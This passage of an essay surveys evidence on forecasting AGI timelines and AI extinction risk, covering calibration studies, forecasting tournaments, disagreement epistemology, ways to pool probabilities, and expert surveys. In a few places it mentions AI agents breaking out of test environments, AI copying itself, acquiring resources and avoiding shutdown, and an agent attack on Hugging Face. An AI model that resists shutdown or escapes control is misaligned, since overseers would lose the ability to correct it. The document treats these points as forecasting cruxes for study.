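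One explanation is that people begin with a best guess and don't move far enough from it. This can happen even when they have better information. A 1973 experiment gave 31 people detailed historical data for each of 14 quantities, such as eight years of consumer prices, and asked them to forecast the next value. The ranges they gave were supposed to have a 98% chance of containing that value, but missed it 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 quantities, the range from the lowest to the highest value in the data would have contained the next value.

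Forecast ranges miss more often when people look further ahead. Thirty-two graduate students played a game in which they managed a factory and forecast events one, two or three game days later. The ranges they gave with 98% confidence missed 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two and 32% at three. The students didn't widen their ranges enough to allow for knowing less about the more distant days.

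The form of the question also affects people's estimates. When one group of students named values to fit given probabilities, their 98% ranges missed the true value 34% of the time. Another group received the values and supplied the probabilities, answering questions such as "What is the chance that Canada has more than 25 million people?", and missed only 5% of the time. Sarma and colleagues report that AI surveys using the same definition of AGI can get answers 10 to 15 years apart when they ask the question differently.

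Some people who regularly find out whether they were right avoid overconfidence. In two studies, American weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's highest temperature that should have missed 25% of the time, and the ranges missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence. Even forecasters with this kind of practice may do badly on a less familiar task. Another group, asked to forecast temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, gave ranges that were much too narrow.

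### Forecasts made 25 years in advance

In most of these experiments, somebody already knew the answers. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts about the future in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. People had made these forecasts in 1988 and 1997, about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, they estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one. In 1997, they also estimated how likely certain countries were to break up and certain borders were to move.

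Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success, because the changes are slow, have known causes, and are neither very rare nor very common. Over 25 years, 12% of the possible nuclear declarations happened, as did 23% of the possible changes to countries and borders. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better, with the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew how often such changes would happen and gave that probability every time.

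| Subject and forecasters | Same probability every time | Forecasters' score | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.078 | 0.034 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.076 | 0.057 | 25% |
| Borders, specialists | 0.128 | 0.097 | 24% |
| Borders, others | 0.128 | 0.092 | 28% |

All four groups beat the imaginary person, which is impressive because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often the changes would happen. All were well calibrated. The nuclear weapons specialists did best because they were much better at telling which countries would get the bomb. Specialists in borders and secession had no such advantage over other people.

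Forecasts became less accurate further into the future, and the error grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of this loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. A person who answered every border question with the true 25-year frequency of changes would have had an error score of about 0.17. The trend that Tetlock and colleagues fitted to the scores puts the forecasters at roughly 0.16 at 25 years, which is hardly better. The same trend gives the nuclear specialists about 0.06, compared with 0.10 for someone who used the true frequency, so they still knew something useful about the world 25 years ahead.

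Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they studied, since alarming forecasts make a field look important. Forecasters did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists overestimated it less than the others did. Both groups' forecasts about borders were too low on average. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that people who study AI risk must be exaggerating it, because only 15 nuclear specialists took part, and because many people enter AI safety already worried about AI, whereas people don't become nuclear specialists because they already believe nuclear weapons will destroy humanity.

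The study has other weaknesses, which Tetlock and colleagues admit. It had just 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who each spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. They could answer only in steps of 10%, and rounded anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero, and nobody can tell whether a given zero meant 4% or one in a billion.

The results also depend on how history happened to turn out. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, which Tetlock and colleagues think was moderately plausible, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The 1997 forecasters also gave probabilities for a nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, and the last of these forecasts comes due in 2097.

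AGI is harder to forecast far ahead than either of these. Several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, so specialists could study what those countries had in common. AGI forecasters have no earlier cases to study, and the technology changes from year to year.

### Predictions of human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) that more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A forecast of about 20 years is convenient for the forecaster because it is near enough to interest an audience and far enough off that few people will remember it when it fails. If forecasters had based their dates on knowledge of the technology, one would expect the predicted wait to have shrunk over the years.

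Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, and people have often repeated this finding. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later discovered that it came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded something about how each person reached their prediction, not whether the person was an expert. The 95 predictions therefore don't show whether expertise helps.

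Because AGI has not arrived, every prediction whose date has passed was too early. Someone who said in 1970 that AGI would come in 2300 may be further from the truth than someone who said 1990, but nobody can yet count that as an error. Until AGI arrives, we can identify only the predictions that were too early. Many old forecasts are also too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found when it looked at long-range forecasts in general. For example, "our grandchildren will live with thinking machines" gives no date by which it could be judged false.

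In surveys, by contrast, the predicted dates have moved earlier. In about a year, AI researchers moved their median date for AI that outperforms people at every task 13 years earlier, and their median date for the full automation of labour from 2164 to 2116. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues.

These changes show that the old dates were less firm than they looked, though they don't prove that the new ones are right. Someone who has taken all the available evidence into account should be as ready to move a date later as to move it earlier, and should not often have to move it by decades. Either the earlier forecasters gave too little weight to the chance of rapid progress or the later ones have overreacted to it, and it won't be clear which until AGI arrives or a long time passes without it.

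### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, covered several threats to human survival. Its designers wanted to know what people believed and whether arguments would change their minds. Participants read background material, including earlier estimates, and debated the questions before giving their final probabilities. Eighty-eight superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question of whether AI would cause human extinction.

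| AI causes human extinction by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups disagreed most about the near future, partly because they expected AGI at different times. The superforecasters typically gave only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length on the dangers of AI, would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. Someone who thinks AGI will probably come after 2050 has little reason to expect it to kill everyone before then.

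Estimates varied enormously around each group's median. Some superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' answers lay between one in 1,000 and near-certainty. Debate did little to narrow the disagreement, either here or in a later project that paired sceptics with worried forecasters.

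A parallel survey of the public showed how easily the form of a question can change people's estimates of very small probabilities. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Others answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and their median was below one in ten million. Most people have probably never thought about the difference between one in 1,000 and one in a million, so they rely on the scale the researcher supplies. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but their estimates differed by a factor of up to 100 billion, which suggests that some of them may have had similar trouble.

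The tournament also asked about events in the next few years, and in 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2035 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, and the median expert expected this in 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Participants also underestimated scores on several standard tests of AI.

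The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, but both did badly. The questions all concerned the same few years of unexpectedly fast progress, so someone who didn't foresee how quickly language models would improve would have got nearly all of them wrong for the same reason. Forecasters made the opposite mistake with some climate technologies, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which advanced more slowly than they expected. Across questions on all subjects, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts.

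### Too slow and too fast

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of superforecasters. Someone who held both median expert views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

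Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, so a single occupation that AI is slow to master could delay it for years. Even so, the panel may be repeating the mistake of 2022. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. But AI systems that score well on tests are not yet reliable at ordinary office work, so the panel could be wrong about the tests and still be roughly right about when AGI will arrive.

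*AI 2027* erred the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred. In early 2026 AI Futures Project compared its scenario with what had happened in 2025 and found that the things it could measure had advanced at about two-thirds of the predicted speed. At that rate, an event three years into the scenario would take four and a half years. Its less numerical predictions, about how companies would use AI and what the systems would be like, had been more accurate. The group was grading its own forecast and had an interest in a good result, but it still reported that it had been too early.

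A scenario also differs from a forecast. To tell a detailed story, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to choose one date for each event, although they thought many other dates were possible. Events could run slower than the story and still fall well inside their probability distributions. The grade is therefore a poor test of whether they were well calibrated, though it fairly tests the pace they presented as plausible.

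The tournament forecasters and *AI 2027* were therefore wrong in opposite directions about overlapping periods. It is risky to move every forecast of AGI earlier because of the Mathematical Olympiad, or later because of *AI 2027*. A forecaster's past errors are most useful for correcting that forecaster's next prediction on the same subject, and even then the forecaster may have learned from them. By the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier again.

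### From short questions to long ones

No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, and nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of human extinction. Anyone who trusts a forecaster on these questions because of a good record on shorter-term ones is therefore assuming that the skill carries over.

Tetlock and colleagues provide the best evidence that people who forecast well at short range sometimes also forecast well at long range. Nuclear specialists made more accurate forecasts than others about nuclear questions at short range, and still did at 25 years. On borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range, everyone's accuracy fell faster. If AI follows the same pattern, people who are good at forecasting what AI will do next year should also know more than others about what it will do in 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that some inputs to AI forecasts, such as trends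 in computing power, follow from the economics of hardware and help predict the near future.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute found no meaningful relationship between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk. A good short-range record may still be evidence of skill, but in this case it didn't favour either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

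Short forecasting records are also easy to misread. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe simulations of a badly calibrated person who says 80% when the right figure is 70%, and 20% when the right figure is 35%. On a test of 100 questions, this person may have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. Very few people have made 100 forecasts about AI that anyone can score. If many of those forecasts depend on the same thing, such as how much larger models improve, they contain less information than their number suggests.

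People who forecast extinction also lack the feedback that keeps weather forecasters calibrated. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Someone who forecasts AI test scores learns the results within months and could become well calibrated about test scores, but would still get no feedback about extinction. Forecasters may even influence the outcome, because a frightening forecast can lead companies and governments to take precautions. If the precautions work, the forecast will look wrong even if it was right about what would have happened without them.

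Waiting would hardly help to decide between the tournament's two groups. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance that the median superforecaster has the right probability of extinction by AI by 2100, and a 50% chance that the median AI expert does. The superforecaster gives humanity a 99.62% chance of escaping it, and the expert gives 97%. If humanity does escape, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in the superforecaster's favour by 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027. More than 70 years of waiting would then have raised the person's credence in the superforecaster's figure from 50% to 50.7%.

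Questions on which the two sides expect different answers are far more informative. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding tournaments on intermediate milestones and regularly checking influential forecasting models against what happens. They suggest watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or that automates more than half of AI research. Suppose someone who expects AGI soon gives one of these a 60% chance by a certain date, and someone who expects it much later gives it 10%. If it happens by then, a person who had considered the two views equally likely should now give the first a probability of 86%. If it doesn't, they should give the second 69%.

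Milestones like these mostly test beliefs about when AGI will arrive. A superforecaster who expected the gold medal in 2035 learned in 2025 that AI was improving much faster than they had thought. That gave them good reason to expect AGI sooner, but they learned very little about whether people would be able to control it. To test beliefs about control, forecasters would have to predict things like how often AI agents will break out of a test environment next year, or whether a method that makes a small model honest will still work on a larger one.

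## How far disagreement with experts should change your mind

Whatever probability you give to an AI catastrophe, some well-informed people will think it much too high or much too low. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament still finished far apart after debating the question. When someone who knows as much as you do reaches a very different figure, at least one of you has probably made a mistake, and it may be you. Philosophers call such disagreement higher-order evidence, because it concerns how reliable your reasoning is rather than how AI will behave. Ord treats it as a reason to hold a broad distribution. Some writers think it should change your mind much more than that, and others think much less.

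### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must have the same credence in a claim if they started from the same prior, both update it by Bayes' rule, and their current credences are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence and never show it to each other.

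Suppose Ines and Tom both start out thinking there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, or odds of 1:4. Ines sees evidence that multiplies the odds by six, which takes her to 60%. Tom sees different evidence that triples them, which takes him to 43%. When they share their estimates, each can work out from their common starting point how strong the other's evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Ines should triple her odds and Tom should multiply his by six, which brings both to 18:4, or 82%. That is higher than either estimate before they talked, so reaching agreement doesn't always mean settling on a figure between the two.

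This works only because each knows the other's prior. If Ines doesn't know Tom's, she can't tell whether his 43% reflects strong evidence or a strong hunch. People have different priors about AI, and they often doubt that their opponents are reasoning well. Much of the evidence is also public, so they differ mostly in how they interpret it. The theorem can't settle whose prior is better, but it shows that if two people still disagree after a long and honest exchange, they must have different priors, or one of them must be reasoning badly or not trusting the other.

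### Giving a peer equal weight

An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as good at judging the question as you are. The philosopher David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends who each work out in their heads each person's equal share of a restaurant bill. They have been right equally often in the past, but this time one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less sure of their own answer and take the other's about as seriously.

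Adam Elga defends this equal-weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose you and a friend judge a series of close horse races, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. If you side with yourself whenever you disagree, you will eventually count more mistakes by your friend than by yourself and conclude that you are the better judge, even though nobody has checked the results. Elga thinks this is absurd. He recommends estimating, before you think about the question or hear your friend's answer, how likely you are to be right if the two of you disagree. If you do disagree, he thinks you should be that confident in your own answer.

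In the bill example, a friend who says each person owes $450, more than the whole table's bill, has obviously made a mistake, and Christensen allows you to stay confident. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because a person who puts the risk at 50% and one who puts it at 0.1% may each think the other has made an equally obvious mistake, and they have no known total to check their estimates against.

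Elga accepts that his equal-weight view requires little change of mind in large moral and political disputes. Opponents on abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither regards the other as a peer. Disputes about AI are often like this. That makes the view easier to accept, but it also gives each side an excuse to ignore the other.

### Whether the original evidence still counts

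Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view makes the evidence itself irrelevant once everyone has given an opinion. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 10%. One person judges it correctly and says 10%, but their peer misjudges it and says 70%. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 40%, even though one reasoned well and the other badly. If both had misjudged the evidence and said 70%, they could stay at 70%, however badly they had reasoned.

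In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly argued that a person who has judged the evidence correctly need not change their view much just because a peer disagrees. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he gave other people's opinions more weight, arguing that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what your peers make of it. If many people independently reach the same conclusion, he argued, their agreement can outweigh almost everything else.

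Someone who has misjudged the evidence feels just as sure as someone who hasn't, so a rule that lets whoever is right change their mind less is hard to follow. Kelly's view is still useful as a reason to recheck the arguments before averaging opinions. Many people repeated Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts predict the same dates for AI, but their agreement added no evidence that it was true. Grace found the mistake only by looking at the spreadsheet.

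### Modesty and its critics

In his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), the British doctor Gregory Lewis goes further than Elga, arguing that on nearly every question people should adopt the view that experts generally hold and give their own opinion no extra weight for being theirs. Few people have good reason to think they judge better than a typical expert, and the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the forecasts that go into it. Lewis suggests keeping one credence based on your own reading of the arguments, to use in discussion so that other people hear an independent opinion, and another that takes everybody's views into account, to act on.

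Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argues that experts deserve trust when the system they work in rewards people for correcting mistakes. Anyone who notices that a share price is obviously too low can make money by buying, which corrects the price. But nobody could get rich by correcting the Bank of Japan when it kept money too tight, so Yudkowsky felt free to believe the economists who criticised it. He thinks the bank's later change of policy, and the growth that followed, proved them right.

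Stories like this leave out the people who were sure the experts were wrong but were mistaken themselves. Yudkowsky's test is still useful for AI. Nobody can profit from having been right about human extinction, so no market corrects expert opinion on it. That is a reason to put less trust in the experts, and equally in Yudkowsky's own near-certainty that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

Lewis's rule is hard to apply because people have to use their own judgement to decide who the experts are. On AI risk, that decision can change the answer from well under 1% to 50% or more.

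### Three ways to combine 50% and 0.1%

Suppose you trust two people equally, and one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% while the other says 0.1%. Their ordinary average is 25%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together, is √(0.5 × 0.001), or 2.2%. You can also convert the probabilities to odds, here 1:1 and 1:999, and take the geometric mean of those, which gives about 1:32, or 3.1%.

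Aaronson gives a 2% chance to the classic scenario in which a superintelligence with the wrong goal destroys humanity. He says, half in jest, that he got this figure more or less by taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his friends in AI safety might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might, so that both camps would sneer at him equally. He puts a much higher probability on an existential catastrophe in which AI plays some part, since he expects AI to play a part in almost everything.

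The rules give different results because they measure the distance between probabilities differently. An average depends on absolute differences, so replacing a forecast of 0.1% with one in a million barely changes it. The geometric rules depend on ratios, so the same change affects them much more.

| Rule | 50% and 0.1% | 50% and one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 25% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 2.2% | 0.07% |
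| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The plain geometric mean can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. It combines 50% and 99.9% chances of *no* catastrophe into 70.7%, which together with the 2.2% chance of catastrophe makes only 73%. Scaling both figures up to total 100% turns the 2.2% into 3.1%, the same result as pooling odds.

Averaging the two probabilities makes sense if you think one of the two people has the right model and you can't tell which. If one of them puts the risk at 50%, a one in two chance that they're right adds 25 percentage points to your estimate, however low the other figure is. Pooling odds makes more sense if both have looked at much the same evidence, and one has somewhat overestimated its strength while the other has somewhat underestimated it.

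The choice also affects how the pooled figure responds to new evidence. Suppose both people see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Pooling odds gives 24% whether they pool before or after they update. With averaging, the order matters. Their updated credences are 91% and 1%, which average 46%, but updating the original average of 25% gives 77%. If one of the two models is right, 77% is the correct answer, because the evidence also makes the model that gave 50% more likely to be the right one. Someone who keeps giving the two people equal weight after one of them has predicted events better is ignoring evidence about which model is right.

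If one forecaster says exactly zero, both geometric rules give zero, whatever everyone else says, and some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. Averaging has the opposite weakness, since one person who says 99% can outweigh dozens who say 0.1%. None of the three rules could combine Ines's 60% and Tom's 43% into 82%, because their results always lie between the lowest and highest forecasts.

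### Opinions that people copy from one another

Combining many opinions helps because different people's errors partly cancel out. If people share their errors, there is less to cancel. When any two people's errors have a correlation ρ, a group of n is worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two, and even a million people could never be worth more than that.

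*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers a standard survey question about the risk. The answers clustered around 10%. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including what people have written about AI risk, so the 241 answers may contain little more information than a handful would. People who read the same few books and work in the same few offices can have a similar, less extreme problem. When a safety researcher says 10% and ten colleagues agree, their agreement is much stronger evidence if they had settled on their figures before hearing the researcher's.

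### Who the experts are

At least four groups could claim to be experts on whether AI will threaten humanity. Each of them lacks something important.

| Group | What they know well | Incentives | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | how current methods work, often in one narrow area | their careers depend on the field's reputation | people who expect AI to be useful |
| Safety researchers | the arguments and experiments about controlling AI | their funding depends on the problem being serious | people who already worry about AI |
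| Forecasters | how to turn mixed evidence into a probability | rewards for accuracy on short-range questions | people with good records on current events, or with a strong interest in AI |
| Heads of AI companies | unreleased models and future plans | they need investors, customers and friendly governments | people willing to bet a company on AI |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, gives company heads more credit than many critics do. They have an obvious motive to exaggerate, but they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, if somewhat too optimistic. Published researchers did worse at predicting when AI would write simple Python code. In 2022 they expected it to take until about 2027, but AI could do it by 2024 at the latest. Publishing good papers on one kind of algorithm doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting progress across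 the whole field.

Forecasters also disagree among themselves. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament typically gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2047. In 2023 Samotsvety, whose members also have excellent records but had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. Studying AI may lead people to expect AGI sooner, or people who expect it soon may be more inclined to study AI. Some of the gap is also due to timing, because ChatGPT appeared in the year between the forecasts.

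The same puzzle arises with people who work at AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and people with something to say were the most likely to accept. The series therefore shows that some insiders are very worried, but not how many.

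People who quote insiders' figures often drop the conditions attached to them. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% without giving a date, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% "within the next decade". The summary above the article has "this decade" instead, which could move the deadline from 2036 to 2030. Because these figures cover different periods and conditions, their average would not be an estimate of any one risk.

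Estimates of the risk depend on which experts are asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, that asked four groups to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate the long-run effect on humanity. On average, people who had attended two conferences on AGI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, and those from a conference on the philosophy of AI put it at 18%. The 100 most cited AI authors gave 8%, and members of a Greek AI association gave 6%. The two more worried groups, whose conferences Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise, were also more likely to reply. The response rate was 65% for the AGI conferences and 49% for the philosophy conference, compared with 29% for the cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. The overall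 average of 18% therefore depends heavily on who chose to reply.

### What three recent surveys asked

AI Impacts ran the largest recent survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% answered, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The survey asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

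The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The question has no deadline and also covers a permanent loss of power that leaves people alive, so it would be wrong to quote the result as "a 10% chance that AI kills us all this century". The researchers' dates are also hard to reconcile, as they were in the 2023 survey. Their median was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

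In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method, which she partly blames on the group's brief description of the 2022 round. A low response rate would bias the result if worried researchers were more or less likely to answer than unworried ones, but not by itself. Portfolio adds that the survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less, and that the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. They predate the attack on Hugging Face and most of the recent progress.

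In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

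These figures sound more alarming than AI Impacts', but "catastrophe" has a much weaker meaning here. It includes anything that causes more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The 24 risks also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under several of them. If they were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 71%, which the panel never claimed. The exchange between rounds clears up misunderstandings but makes the final answers less independent, so 272 people who have read one another's reasons provide less evidence than 272 who haven't.

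For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers. Field asked how much they agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both, which suggests that some people respond more to a statement's tone than to what it implies.

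Field also asked about technical ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim, used in MIRI's argument, that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried, which Field takes as a sign that better teaching would help. But people who find the arguments silly have little reason to study them, so their low concern could just as easily be the cause of their ignorance. Safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard tools of machine learning.

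Even a carefully worded survey can be misreported if its results are read carelessly. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its expert panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later corrected this. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had best matched events, and their average prediction was 23%. Someone could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario.

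### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find out what would resolve the disagreement that surveys only record. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote to each other, talked on video calls and revised their forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

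| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

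Measured in odds, the two groups moved by similar amounts, though in percentage points only the worried group seems to have moved. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2 and the worried group's fell by a factor of 1.33, which still left the worried group's odds about 200 times the sceptics'. Not all of the movement came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

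Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the result. The groups agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

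The two groups approached these questions from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Aumann's theorem applies only to people who share the same priors, and these groups didn't, so it's unsurprising that 80 hours of discussion didn't produce agreement.

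Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, which are questions that should be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. A good crux can move someone's estimate in either direction. For example, a worried participant with an estimate of 25% might see a 20% chance of some reassuring event. They would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, the two new estimates average 25%, as they must if the original estimate already took both possibilities into account.

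One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, and years of progress without one would make the worried group worry less. Yet even this question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Most of the other good cruxes mattered to only one side. The worried group cared most about progress in controlling AI, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI that visibly seeks power. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, hardly mattered to either group. A sceptic who asked for demonstrations in 2023 should count the attack on Hugging Face as a partial demonstration, although those agents did not show that they could resist being shut down.

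Another informative question for each group was whether its own members would have changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. If so, opinions within each group are linked, and 11 people who watch one another for signals provide less evidence than 11 independent judges.

An outsider who gave the groups equal weight would get 10% by averaging their final medians and 1.7% by pooling the odds. Both figures may be too low for existential catastrophe as usually defined, because the project counted only extinction and a collapse lasting a million years. It would not have counted a future in which AI permanently ruled a large and comfortable human population. Even the sceptics gave a 30% chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low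 human well-being, and one of them described a 1% risk as high.

### An hour at Harvard

An audience at Harvard changed its mind much faster. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Kestin and Soares used AI Impacts' wording to ask about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

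The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew less about the arguments beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
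| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

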